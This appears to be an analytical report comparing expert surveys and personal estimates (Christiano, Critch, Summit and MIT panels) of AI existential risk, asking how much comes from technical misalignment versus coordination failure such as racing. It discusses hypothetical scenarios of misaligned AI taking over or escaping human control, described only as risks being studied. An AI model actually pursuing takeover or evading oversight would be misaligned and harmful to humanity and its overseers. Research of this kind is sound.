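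The comments also show that misalignment risk, which looks like the most technical entry on the list, could be reduced partly by collective action rather than alignment research. One expert expected some help from methods that detect scheming AI, but thought much of the reduction would come from slowing AI progress and from rules that force laboratories to adopt basic security. Another said that only governments and regulators could efficiently defuse a race, and so held them among those mainly responsible for preventing misalignment.

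Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the largest reductions were for risks with high starting values. Experts may have thought those risks easier to reduce, they may have known of work already under way, or the numbers may have had more room to fall. The survey data can't show which of these reasons apply. Competition started lower than dangerous capabilities but fell by about as many points, so room to fall is probably not the whole explanation for its reduction, though a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

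Five risks stayed above 10% even with mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues argue that much of this is explained by structural forces that safeguards on AI models can't remove, such as the advantages of owning huge amounts of computing power. This is plausible for inequality and power centralisation. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's summary for the public, also suggests that competition between companies or countries is one reason risks stay high. That may be right, but the panel rated competition itself well below 10%, which doesn't fit that explanation well.

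The result is also limited to "pragmatic" measures. Neither an international halt to AI development nor the two million researcher-years in Bensinger's question would be a modest, practical measure. An expert might think modest cooperation does more good than modest research and still think only a huge research effort could make the risk very small.

The panel also rated who should deal with each risk, but these ratings don't separate the two kinds of remedy either. Developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies both received high ratings for nearly every risk. Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action by developers is not enough, because developers have an incentive not to slow down. They base this argument mostly on economics and the experts' comments. They did not ask the experts which measures would work.

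### Objections from the panel

Saeri and colleagues published some of the panel's objections with the results. One expert called the question about inequality "severely flawed" because AI had already done substantial harm by the survey's standard, and would do so even if it benefited society overall. The same expert asked where to put losses between 10 and 100 billion dollars, which fall between the severe and catastrophic levels. The gap appeared when the team raised the catastrophic threshold after a trial with six experts. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap but judged that a sixth level would make the survey more tiring without adding much precision.

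At least one expert seems to have misremembered the threshold, since a comment on false information refers to a "catastrophic $20B level", a fifth of the real one. One mistake is weak evidence about 272 people, but a table with five levels and ten kinds of harm is hard to keep in mind while estimating probabilities for several risks.

One expert raised a more serious objection, asking whether harm meant the total damage or the difference from a world without AI. The expert's example was a formula that estimates kidney function less accurately for some groups of patients, who may miss out on transplants as a result. If their only alternative is a better test that their insurance won't cover, it isn't clear how many of the deaths to attribute to the formula.

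The same difficulty affects competition, perhaps more severely. To estimate how much harm a race causes, one has to imagine AI development without it, which could mean a single company working alone, a group of cooperating governments or no advanced AI at all. Bensinger's survey described the world that respondents should compare with ours. Saeri and colleagues did not specify a comparison, so two panelists who expected the same events could give different ratings for the harm from competition.

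## The February 2026 survey of people who lead work on existential risk

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people who lead organisations, or shape opinion, in the field of existential risk. In February 2026, before that year's meeting, the organisers asked attendees how likely a catastrophe was, when they expected AGI, and where the field should put more effort. They did not ask how much of the probability of catastrophe came from each cause. On average, respondents wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, and slightly less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. These answers don't show which risk respondents think is larger, because someone can think a risk is the larger of the two and still want to move effort away from it.

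The organisers published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them, and acknowledged that this adds to the bias from who attended. They gave no response rate. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote most of the published summary, and the organisers checked its claims by hand and found no errors.

### One probability for every cause

The survey asked respondents for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and all were between 5% and 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more. The median and mean fall between those for Bensinger's two questions in 2021, but he asked different people about different events, so the similarity isn't evidence that opinion has stayed the same.

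The question doesn't mention AI, so a respondent could include an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war in which AI plays no part. At least one respondent had such risks in mind. They thought full extinction was fairly hard to bring about, and said most of their probability came from indirect effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Most of the others were probably thinking mainly of AI, given their field and the rest of the questionnaire. Even so, 25% is an upper limit on what the median respondent would have said about AI alone, and nobody knows how much lower that answer would have been.

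Respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" includes. One would not count a future in which considered human preferences still have a major influence, even if humans as they exist today are gone. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. In the discussion of the results, one commenter put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with an estimate that about a quarter of takeovers would lead to extinction within 300 years. Together, these figures imply about a 9% chance of extinction through such a takeover, so this person's answer would depend mostly on whether living under the AI counts as disempowerment.

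One respondent came close to explaining their view of the causes. They wrote that competition between companies and countries means that "we build superintelligence", and that they couldn't see how humans would keep control of something so much more intelligent. The catastrophe they expect requires both a race and a failure to control what it produces, so it would count as either a coordination failure or a technical failure.

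### Where respondents wanted more effort

The organisers then asked whether, "on the current margin", the community working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to each of several risks and fields. The scale ran from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more".

AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, got the highest average score, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. Work on "better futures", which aims to make the long-term future go well rather than just avoid disaster, got +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover got −0.14, but this lean against work on it is a much less firm result than the enthusiasm for work on human takeover. If all 59 people answered, their scores for misaligned AI add up to −8, so the average would have been zero if eight people had each answered one step higher.

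AI-enabled human takeover is also a poor stand-in for coordination failure, because it is mainly a kind of misuse. A race between states might make a coup easier, but the category covers coups whether or not there is a race.

In another question, respondents chose up to three fields, from a list of 14, that most needed significantly more resources. The leading choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%. If every respondent had chosen three fields and the choices had been spread evenly across the list, each field would have got about 21%, so 15% is low but not negligible. The question also doesn't distinguish respondents who would have ranked technical research fourth from those who would cut its resources.

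People can choose a political remedy for a technical problem, so these respondents' choice of fields doesn't show that they see institutions, rather than science, as the weak point, though some of them may. Barnett and Scher want an international halt largely because they expect developers to lose control of advanced AI. Someone with their views could choose advocacy and US–China relations and still attribute almost all of the risk to nobody knowing how to align a superintelligent system. One respondent wanted a separate category for slowing or pausing AI, which they would have marked "much more". They thought this would be hard to achieve but considered the alternatives that go ahead at full speed very fragile. They didn't say whether that was because alignment is hard, because companies are careless, or both.

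The result for technical research is compatible with the faith in research that Bensinger's respondents showed in 2021. Bensinger's respondents were imagining an enormous research effort, while the Summit's respondents were considering how to use the next grant or the next few hires.

### Short and long timelines

Views on misaligned AI, which averaged −0.14, differed by when respondents expected AGI. Those who gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2032 or earlier leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who gave a later date leaned substantially towards less. According to the organisers, those with later dates account for almost all of the negative result.

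The survey's risk estimates can't show whether people with longer timelines think misaligned AI is less dangerous, because the estimates cover every cause of catastrophe. Respondents with shorter timelines did tend to give higher probabilities of catastrophe, but the correlation was only −0.25. Differences in timelines would account for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates, and in a group of 59, a correlation of that size is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

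Different expectations about when AGI will arrive could alone explain the split, even between people who agree exactly on how likely a misaligned AI is to take over. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 may want everyone available to work on the systems that companies are about to build, while someone who expects it in 2037 may think current researchers have time to make progress and the field should meanwhile start on problems few people have studied.

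The dividing line is also strange because it depends on when AI can do physical work. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people do them. That includes the jobs of builders, barbers and waiters, and several respondents said that physical work had made their dates later. One would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone, which is enough to move a person from one group to the other. A misaligned AI might well be dangerous before robots can do these physical jobs, so some people in the "long timelines" group may expect the danger about as soon as people in the other group do.

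"Long" timelines are relative in this survey too. Three quarters of respondents gave 2036 or an earlier year, and nobody gave a year after 2045. The 2023 AI Impacts forecast for machines that outdo people at every task was 2047, later than any of these answers, though it used a more demanding standard. The Summit respondents with longer timelines are still unlikely to resemble the people outside the field who doubt that advanced AI is near.

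### How the larger risk can get the lower score

A respondent's score for a risk depends on how likely the catastrophe is, how much extra work would reduce that likelihood, how much the community already does about it, and what everyone else is doing. Respondents' comments mention all of these except the likelihood. One thought national security agencies would probably handle AI-enabled bioterrorism in the near term, so the community should spend less on it. The same person thought those agencies were a more likely source of authoritarian risks, so outsiders needed to work on those. Another gave human takeover a high score partly because politicians and the public might understand it more easily, which makes progress more likely. A third considered every item on the list extremely important, so they scored mainly by which seemed most neglected.

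That third approach makes the answers useless as risk estimates, though it is a sensible way to answer the question the organisers asked. Suppose a respondent puts the total risk at 25%, the survey's median, and believes the following. (The numbers are invented, and the two catastrophes can't both happen.)

| | Misaligned AI takeover | AI-enabled human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe now | 20% | 5% |
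| People working on it now | 1,000 | 50 |
| Effect of doubling that number | Removes a tenth of the risk | Removes a tenth of the risk |
| Probability after 50 people move from misaligned AI to human takeover | 20.16% | 4.5% |

Moving these 50 people removes a twentieth of the staff working on misaligned AI, which raises that risk by about 0.16 percentage points. It also doubles the number of people working on human takeover, which lowers that risk by 0.5 points, so the total falls from 25% to about 24.7%. This respondent should want less work on misaligned AI and more on human takeover, even though they think misaligned AI is four times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

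They should still want to move the 50 people even if they put the risk from human takeover at only 2%. Doubling the staff would then remove 0.2 points, more than the 0.16 points lost. The risk with the lower score would be ten times as large as the other.

If doubling the work on human takeover removed only a fiftieth of the 5% risk, because coups are hard for outsiders to prevent, the gain would be 0.1 percentage points and moving the 50 people would make things worse. Two respondents who agree on the probabilities and staff numbers could therefore give opposite scores because they disagree about how much the work reduces the risk.

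Memos that attendees wrote for the Summit support the idea that many of them were thinking about neglect. The organisers report broad agreement in the memos that risks from aligned AI, such as concentration of power, "could be equally important to alignment" and deserve much more attention than they get. This is the closest the published material comes to comparing the two dangers. However, it is the organisers' summary of the memos, and "could be equally important" is compatible with thinking that misalignment is the bigger risk.

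In the memos, attendees also disagreed about how well alignment is going. Some thought it might be solvable, and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying signs in models trained with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Others thought current models were meaningfully misaligned, in a way that would be an existential danger in more capable systems. Attendees in either camp might have given misaligned AI a low score, the first because they thought the risk had fallen and the second because more of the usual research seemed unlikely to help.

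### Jan's objection

In the comments under the published results, a commenter named Jan objected to presenting them as the views of "leaders and key thinkers" in the field. Jan argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of views, which the comment associated with effective altruism and two of its hubs, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. Jan added that several widely read memos by prominent people had then promoted AI-enabled human takeover as a priority risk, and that the organisers had put those memos high on the reading list. In Jan's view, polling the attendees afterwards would mostly amplify views that were already prominent. Jan guessed that the invited group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

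One of the organisers agreed that the event selected for such views and that some people had answered after seeing an agenda and memos that stressed human takeover. But the organisers had highlighted particular memos only at the beginning, and soon ranked memos by attendees' votes. Memos about risks from aligned AI did very well in the voting, while some of the highlighted memos did less well. The organiser also thought many people had probably answered before they read the memos or saw the full agenda, but did not have complete data on this. If the organiser is right, Jan found a real effect but exaggerated its size.

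The votes don't do much to settle the matter, because people chosen for similar views would vote for memos that express those views, and so would people whom the memos had just persuaded. Comparing the answers that arrived before the memos went up with those that arrived later would be more useful. If the early respondents also gave human takeover about +0.78, the reading list can't have mattered much. The MIT and Queensland panel offers a little outside support, since it ranked the centralisation of power second among its concerns and its members weren't recruited through the Summit's invitation list. That makes it less likely that the worry exists only in one social circle, but the panel didn't rate how much more work the risk needs.

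Jan's other objection, which the organiser did not address, was about the word "margin". Some respondents seem to have wanted more of everything, which assumes that the total budget could grow. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, where wanting more of one thing means wanting less of another. Suppose every respondent thought work on misaligned AI should grow if there were new money but shrink a little if the budget were fixed. Those who assumed new money would answer +1, and those who assumed a fixed budget would answer −1. If 57% assumed a fixed budget, the average would be −0.14, the published figure, even though all the respondents agreed. There is no evidence that this happened, but the lean against work on misaligned AI is small enough for this ambiguity to have produced it.

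### Which schools of thought were missing

Another commenter was worried about how the survey combined its respondents. This person listed five schools of thought outside the group that Jan had described:

- people close to MIRI
- Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI
- academic machine-learning researchers
- people who study the social and political side of safety, and how many agents interact
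- people close to Anthropic, who tend to be more favourable to racing

An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five schools were decently represented. The first commenter had expected about that, but thought each school had only a few real intellectual leaders, and that averaging their views with everyone else's at a large gathering hides what the leaders think. The commenter thought a better test of diversity would be whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each school, and guessed, without knowing who was invited, that the Summit would do moderately well on it.

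These absences could affect the results in different directions. More people from MIRI would probably have raised the risk estimates, as they did in Bensinger's survey. People who study many interacting agents expect humanity to lose influence gradually without anyone taking over, so they might have objected to a list that offers a takeover by AI and a takeover by humans. The organisers did not publish a list of respondents, so outsiders cannot reweight the answers to estimate the effect of a more even mix.

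A third commenter pointed out that selection affects the forecasts for AGI as well as the risk estimates. People who think AGI is far away have less reason to build a career in AI safety. Those who worry about harms from current systems often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

### An earlier survey about plans

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* also asked specialists where effort should go, but in much more detail. Open Philanthropy commissioned the survey from Rethink Priorities, a think tank. In October and November 2022, the team wrote to 229 people it had reason to think were knowledgeable about AI governance and its long-term effects, and 107 of them (47%) replied.

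Respondents described their "theory of victory", their main plan for how humanity could manage the development of transformative AI with good and lasting results. They also rated how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, and could suggest others. Rethink Priorities defined an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular project. Its example from global health was developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. Respondents also estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI and the date by which they expected transformative AI.

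The public announcement describes these questions but contains no results. The team at first shared a summary only with people who asked for access, and expected them to follow a policy on sharing the information further. According to MichaelA and MaxRa (2023), who had announced the survey, the team opened the folder to anyone with the link in July 2023, partly because its view of the risks and benefits had changed, but kept the policy. The released material therefore contains no figures to compare with the Summit's +0.78 and −0.14.

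The design still has advantages over the Summit's. Asking about 53 goals can separate kinds of work that "policy and governance" combines, and asking about plans lets people explain how the parts of their strategy fit together. But a plan doesn't reveal what its author thinks would cause a catastrophe. A respondent might propose a treaty that limits the size of AI systems for thirty years because they think alignment will take that long to solve, or because they expect states with perfectly obedient AI to fight. The plan would be the same in either case, and the intermediate goals would be much the same.

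Priorities can also go out of date even when risk estimates don't. Rethink Priorities collected its answers shortly before or around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when far fewer politicians and officials were paying attention to AI. A respondent who wanted more money for a neglected goal in 2022 could reasonably have dropped that priority a year later because a government had taken it up, without changing their mind about any risk.

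## Why the same beliefs give different splits in different surveys

The five surveys, or groups of surveys, differ in almost everything that could affect a split between technical failure and coordination failure.

| Survey | Date | Respondents | Event | Period | Type of question | Where competition comes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | August 2020 | 75 AI safety and governance researchers | Existential catastrophe due to AI | No date | Conditional shares of six scenarios | Could lead to any scenario, but isn't one itself |
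| Bensinger | May 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | Future drastically less valuable than it could have been | No date | One counterfactual question about research, one question about unintended AI behaviour | Not mentioned |
| AI Impacts | 2022, 2023 and 2024 | 738, 2,778 and 1,580 machine-learning researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date, or 100 years | Probability of the event, worded in three ways | Not mentioned |
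| Saeri and colleagues | September to November 2025 | 272 experts on AI risk and governance | Catastrophic harm, such as a million deaths | To 2030 | Separate ratings of 24 risks | A cause, rated as a risk of its own |
| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | 59 people who lead work on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | Total probability, and priorities for extra work | A priority, but only indirectly, through governance and US–China relations |

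Only Saeri and colleagues asked for the probability of harm from competition itself. Even if one team asked the same people every type of question about the same event and period, their answers about causes would still differ, because "How much of the risk comes from technical failure?" has more than one correct answer.

### One respondent, three correct answers

Suppose a respondent thinks AI will lead to catastrophe unless two things both happen: researchers learn how to make capable AI safe in time, and companies and states coordinate well enough. The respondent gives the first a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.6, and thinks the two are independent, so learning whether one happened would not change the estimate for the other.

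| | Adequate coordination (0.6) | Inadequate coordination (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate safety knowledge (0.7) | 0.42: no catastrophe | 0.28: catastrophe from coordination failure alone |
| Inadequate safety knowledge (0.3) | 0.18: catastrophe from technical failure alone | 0.12: catastrophe with both failures |

The total risk is 0.58. Perfect research would guarantee the knowledge, but coordination would still fail with probability 0.40, so research would remove 0.18, or 31% of the risk. Catastrophes that involve a technical failure have a total probability of 0.30, or 52% of the risk. The second figure is higher because it includes catastrophes in which both failures occur (probability 0.12), which research alone can't prevent.

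| Way of counting | Technical failure | Coordination failure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk that perfecting this one thing would remove | 31% | 48% | 79% |
| Share after splitting the overlap equally | 41% | 59% | 100% |
| Share of catastrophes in which this failure is present | 52% | 69% | 121% |

The equal split has some justification, because it matches the average effect of perfect research in two cases. Perfect research lowers the risk by 0.18 if coordination stays as it is, and by 0.30 if coordination is already perfect. The average is 0.24, which is 41% of the total risk. But a funder acts in a world with one particular level of coordination, so they can't use the average to work out what their money would achieve.

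Coordination failure has a higher figure than technical failure in all three rows, but comparing figures from different rows can reverse that ranking. Taking 52% for technical failure from the bottom row and 48% for coordination failure from the top row would make technical failure look larger. Comparing figures from different surveys can easily produce this kind of mistake.

The respondent would answer 58% to a question about the total risk, such as the broad question from AI Impacts, and 18% to Bensinger's research question. On the panel run by Saeri and colleagues, they could rate misaligned AI at 30% and competition at 40%. If they counted each disaster only under its driver, misaligned AI would fall to 18% and competition would stay at 40%.

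Other answers depend on what respondents think a coordination failure looks like. If they picture companies skipping the safety tests they have, every catastrophe involves AI doing something unintended, so their answer to Bensinger's behaviour question is 58% and the gap between their answers to his two questions is 40 points. If they picture a war between states whose AI does what they intend, the behaviour answer is 30% and the gap is 12 points.

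The conditional shares in the 2020 survey would vary even more. A respondent who expects skipped tests would assign all of the risk to the scenarios about misaligned AI. One who expects wars would assign those scenarios between 31% and 52% of it, depending on where they count the overlap. This variation arises before any analyst sorts the scenarios into technical and coordination failures.

### When either one would be enough

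If instead either adequate knowledge or adequate coordination is enough for safety, the same two probabilities give a risk of only 0.12, because a catastrophe requires both to fail. Perfect research would remove all of that risk, and so would perfect coordination. Campaigners for alignment research and campaigners for a treaty could therefore each correctly attribute the whole risk to the failure they want to prevent.

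Modest improvements also have different effects under the two assumptions. The table shows how much total risk falls when one of the probabilities is raised by 0.1.

| Improvement | If safety needs both | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, from 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Coordination, from 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

When safety needs both knowledge and coordination, better knowledge doesn't help in futures where coordination fails, so working on the weaker of the two, here coordination, does more good. When either is enough, better knowledge doesn't help in futures where coordination would have succeeded anyway, so working on the stronger one, here knowledge, does more good. Two funders could therefore agree on the 0.7 and the 0.6 and still have good reasons to support different work.

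The "both" structure fits someone who expects safety methods to be so slow or expensive that competitors would skip them, as the company with the four-month test did. This person must also think an agreement between developers who don't know how to make AI safe only postpones the disaster.

The "either" structure fits someone who expects safety methods to be cheap enough that every company will use them out of self-interest, and who also thinks governments could refrain from building dangerous systems for as long as necessary. Paul Christiano has said something close to the first part. He was somewhat optimistic that AI might not take over even without new policy, because companies might deal with the problem to make a good product or because their staff were modestly concerned.

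People can also hold half of each view. If safety methods add little burden but no agreement can last, only knowledge matters, so the risk is 30% and perfect coordination removes none of it. If safety methods are too burdensome for anyone in a race to use but a lasting halt is possible, only coordination matters and the risk is 40%. The same two probabilities are therefore compatible with a total risk of 12%, 30%, 40% or 58%. A survey limited to how likely researchers are to solve alignment and how likely companies are to cooperate would miss most of what people disagree about.

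### When the two failures go together

The assumption of independence, made for convenience, is probably false. A fierce race leaves less time for safety research and makes companies less willing to use its findings. Governments cautious enough to agree on limits would probably also fund more safety research.

Suppose the respondent still gives knowledge a 0.7 chance and coordination a 0.6 chance, but now puts the chance of getting both at 0.5 instead of 0.42. If safety needs both, the total risk falls to 0.50, with 0.10 from technical failure alone, 0.20 from coordination failure alone, and 0.20 from both together. Perfect research would now remove 20% of the risk, although technical failure is present in 60% of it. If either is enough for safety, the same correlation raises the risk from 0.12 to 0.20, because the two protections are more likely to fail together.

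The correlation could also be negative. An obviously unsolved technical problem might frighten governments into an agreement, while visible progress on alignment might persuade them that racing is safe. In the extreme case, the two failures never happen together. If safety requires both a technical solution and coordination, the total risk is then 0.70, and the different ways of counting give the same split of 43% for technical failure and 57% for coordination failure.

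The reason the two are correlated also matters. In the positive example, researchers learn enough in 83% of the futures with adequate coordination and in 50% of the others. If this is because coordination gives researchers more time, then perfect coordination would raise the chance of adequate knowledge to 83% and cut the risk from 50% to 17%. If it is only because sensible societies tend to do both things well, perfect coordination would leave the chance of adequate knowledge at 70% and cut the risk to 30%.

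So perfect coordination removes either two thirds or two fifths of the risk, even though the respondent's probabilities are the same in both cases. The researcher in Bensinger's survey who linked a huge research effort to a civilisation with slack made a similar connection, treating research as a sign of patience.

### Christiano's estimates

A few researchers have published personal estimates that separate the causes more explicitly than the surveys do. One person's numbers can't show what a field believes, but they come with explanations, and readers can question the person who gave them.

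In 2023, Paul Christiano estimated a 46% probability that humanity will have "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces his breakdown and charts how the numbers fit together.

| How it happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
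| Those systems don't take over, but they build smarter AI that eventually does | 7% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | 15% |

Takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 points and everything else for 24. Christiano sorted the futures by what happens in them rather than by cause, so these figures don't show how the risk divides between technical failure and coordination failure. For example, a takeover could follow from a coordination failure, such as a race in which every company skipped its tests, and an unwise commitment could be one government's mistake, with no coordination failure involved.

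He also estimated a 20% chance that most humans die within those ten years, with 11 points from AI takeover and the same 9 points from other causes. His probability of "doom" is 46%, 22%, 20% or 11%, depending on what the word means. Around the same time, he said on a podcast that there was perhaps a 10–20% chance of AI takeover with many or most humans dead, which Al-Sibai reported under the headline *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*. That figure is consistent with the breakdown, but someone who read only the headline would not know that he put the chance of a ruined future at 46%, more than twice as high.

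In the discussion of his estimates, Christiano also estimated a roughly 50% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over if nobody made any effort to avoid it, compared with the 15% in his breakdown. In his view, efforts to prevent takeover therefore remove about 35 points of risk. But these efforts include technical research, regulation and voluntary caution by companies, and he considered the meaning of "no effort" seriously ambiguous.

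Another reader asked Christiano how much more pessimistic he would become if every alignment researcher quit the next day. This was close to a question that would separate technical failure from coordination failure. Christiano didn't give a number. He replied that his predictions had little to do with the alignment research then under way, and that it was unclear how hard the problem is.

He warned that his figures had about half a significant digit and that he might say 33%, 50% or 66% on different days. The difference between 22 points for takeover and 24 for everything else is therefore not meaningful.

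### Critch's estimates

AI researcher Andrew Critch has argued for years that safety researchers pay too little attention to multipolar scenarios. His 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI technology, but no single person, organisation or machine is the cause.

In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), he gave a 15–25% probability to extinction from a single out-of-control AI. He gave about 50% to extinction from the way many systems and their users interact, some years after people have built AGI systems that are individually "safe", meaning that they obey their creators and users. In the process he thought most likely, people gradually lose control of the world economy, and some combination of pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict then kills them.

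This 50% is unusually clear evidence about coordination failure, because the definition rules out a failure to make AI obedient. Critch revised his estimates in 2024, in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He gave a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first few AGI systems and die out as a result. He gave an additional 50% chance of extinction through what he now called "industrial dehumanization", in which machines gradually take over all the industries needed to run an economy without people.

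| | Christiano, 2023 | Critch, May 2023 | Critch, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover or loss of control | 22% | 15–25% | 35% |
| Other AI-related causes | 24% | About 50% | 50% |
| What counts | A ruined future, with or without extinction | Extinction | Extinction |

In 2023 Christiano and Critch gave almost the same probability for AI takeover, but Christiano's figure includes takeovers that most people survive. Without those, it would be about half as large. They disagreed more about deaths from other causes. Christiano gave a 9% probability to most humans dying for reasons other than takeover, and Critch gave about 50% to everyone dying that way.

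Critch put the probability of catastrophe from multipolar causes at 50% in both 2023 and 2024. The share of his total risk that came from those causes still fell, from between 67% and 77% to 59%, only because he became more worried about loss of control. The conditional shares for the dominant-AI scenario in the 2020 survey may have fallen for a similar reason.

When the 2024 essay appeared on another forum, as *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a reader asked whether the two dangers overlapped. Critch replied that if humanity loses control of an AI and then dies out through industrial dehumanization, he counts the extinction under loss of control, because nobody could prevent it once control was lost. The 35% and the 50% therefore don't overlap, and add up to 85%.

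But perfect control methods might reduce the total risk by much less than 35 percentage points, because the futures they rescued could still end through industrial dehumanization. Out of 100 futures, 65 survive the first AGI systems, and 50 of those (77%) later end in extinction. If perfect control methods rescued the other 35, and those futures then faced the same later danger, about 27 of them would still end in extinction. By this calculation, which is not Critch's own, the total risk would fall from 85% to 77%, a reduction of about a tenth, even though loss of control accounts for 41% of the original risk.

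The assumption that the rescued futures face the same danger could be wrong. One reader of the 2023 essay suggested that people with safe AGI systems could ask them to solve bargaining and cooperation problems. The reader doubted this would work if the systems were bad at such problems, which are partly philosophical. If the systems were good at them, solving alignment would also make coordination easier, and perfect control methods would remove much more than 8 points.

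Critch's proposed remedies don't match the labels either. He thought the main way to reduce loss of control was to prohibit fully automated AI research through regulation, which is a political remedy for the danger that looks more technical. To counter industrial dehumanization, he wanted global coordination to protect industries that serve people, such as healthcare and agriculture. He thought research on making AI obedient would help with much of the first danger but not the second.

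His account of the second danger only partly fits this report's definition of coordination failure. He expects between 1% and 10% of people to accept or even welcome the replacement of humanity by machines, and to gain power by helping to bring it about. The definition fits everyone else, who fail to agree on a course that most would prefer, but "misuse" might be the better word for what people do when they knowingly use obedient AI to replace humanity.

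The 2023 essay also comes close to giving a conditional forecast about coordination. Critch thought humanity had about a 20% chance of surviving the next 50 years, but less than a 10% chance without a major international effort to regulate AI. Together, these estimates imply that he gave such an effort at least an 11% chance of happening, and more if it wouldn't guarantee survival. This is consistent with his description of the chance of an adequate effort as small. He didn't say how likely survival would be if the effort succeeded, so his numbers don't show how much risk he thought coordination could remove.

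### Questions that would separate the causes better

A survey could ask each respondent for four probabilities of the same catastrophe over the same period:

- the risk as things stand
- the risk if researchers had solved alignment and made the solution cheap
- the risk if all developers and states could make agreements and check that others kept them
- the risk if both of these were true

The imaginary respondent would answer 58%, 40%, 30% and 0% if safety needs both knowledge and coordination, but 12%, 0%, 0% and 0% if either is enough.

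Adding the second and third answers, then subtracting the first and fourth, distinguishes the two structures. The result is +12 points if safety needs both fixes and −12 if either is enough. A positive result means that some catastrophes would happen unless the world fixed both problems. A negative result means that fixing either problem would prevent some catastrophes. A respondent who expected equal amounts of both kinds of catastrophe would get zero, so a follow-up question would still be useful.

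For most real respondents, the fourth answer wouldn't be zero. Even if alignment were cheap and agreements were reliable, that might not stop terrorists or the people whom Critch expects to welcome humanity's replacement. This remaining risk is worth measuring separately, because otherwise respondents have to count it as technical failure or coordination failure, depending on which the survey offers.

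The word "cheap" in the second question is important because some companies will skip an alignment solution that adds four months to every launch. A survey team could ask a further question about this slower solution, and the difference between the two answers would be a fair measure of application failure. Bensinger's question about ten thousand researchers doesn't specify the delay, so respondents have to guess whether so much research would also shorten it.

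The survey would also have to specify what else may change. The best rule is probably to allow only the change named in the question and the consequences of that change. If developers used an agreement to gain ten years for research, the benefits of that research would count towards coordination, as someone funding diplomacy would want. Respondents could not assume that a world with such an agreement must have been wiser from the beginning.

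Each respondent should answer all four questions, because comparing answers from separate groups can produce contradictory results. When AI Impacts asked separate groups about two events, the narrower event got higher answers. The survey could show people their four answers together and let them revise, but it should not require their risk estimates to fall with each improvement. Someone who thinks obedient AI is more useful to terrorists could reasonably believe that solving alignment alone would raise the total risk.

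### What the Forecasting Research Institute found

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked related questions. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which it brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly skilled general forecasters, put it at 0.12%. A later project looked for events that would change such people's minds.

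For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. They turned the warning signs raised in the interviews into 75 questions with precise criteria, then put a selection to eleven concerned experts and eight sceptical superforecasters. Each group estimated how likely each event was, and how likely AI was to cause human extinction (defined as a world population below 5,000) by 2100 if the event happened. Before considering any event, the experts put the risk of extinction at 17% on average and the superforecasters at 0.25%.

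Three of the events are relevant to technical failure and coordination failure. "Change in risk" is the average factor by which a respondent's estimate of extinction risk would change if they learned that the event had happened.

| Event | Experts: chance of event | Experts: change in risk | Superforecasters: chance of event | Superforecasters: change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aligned AGI by 2070 | 46% | 1.5 times | 34% | 0.8 times |
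| AI arms race with several rivals by 2030 | 38% | 1.1 times | 39% | 1.0 times |
| High AI investment with poor signs of safety by 2070 | 19% | 4.2 times | 38% | 1.3 times |

The experts seemed to care much more about alignment than about an arms race. Their 17% estimate would fall to about 10% if an aligned AGI existed by 2070, but only to about 16% if there were no arms race by 2030. The 10% and 16% are rough calculations that treat the experts' average answers as a single person's.

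This is weak evidence that technical failure is the bigger danger. Only six experts answered the question about aligned AGI, and only four answered the one about an arms race. The arms race question would resolve as true if the United States and China both spent heavily on AI, did little research together and stayed near economic parity. It would also resolve as true if private investment was very high and no company dominated. The absence of an arms race could therefore mean that one company had beaten all the others, which would not be successful coordination. The two questions also have different deadlines, and an expert might expect a race after 2030 whatever happens before then.

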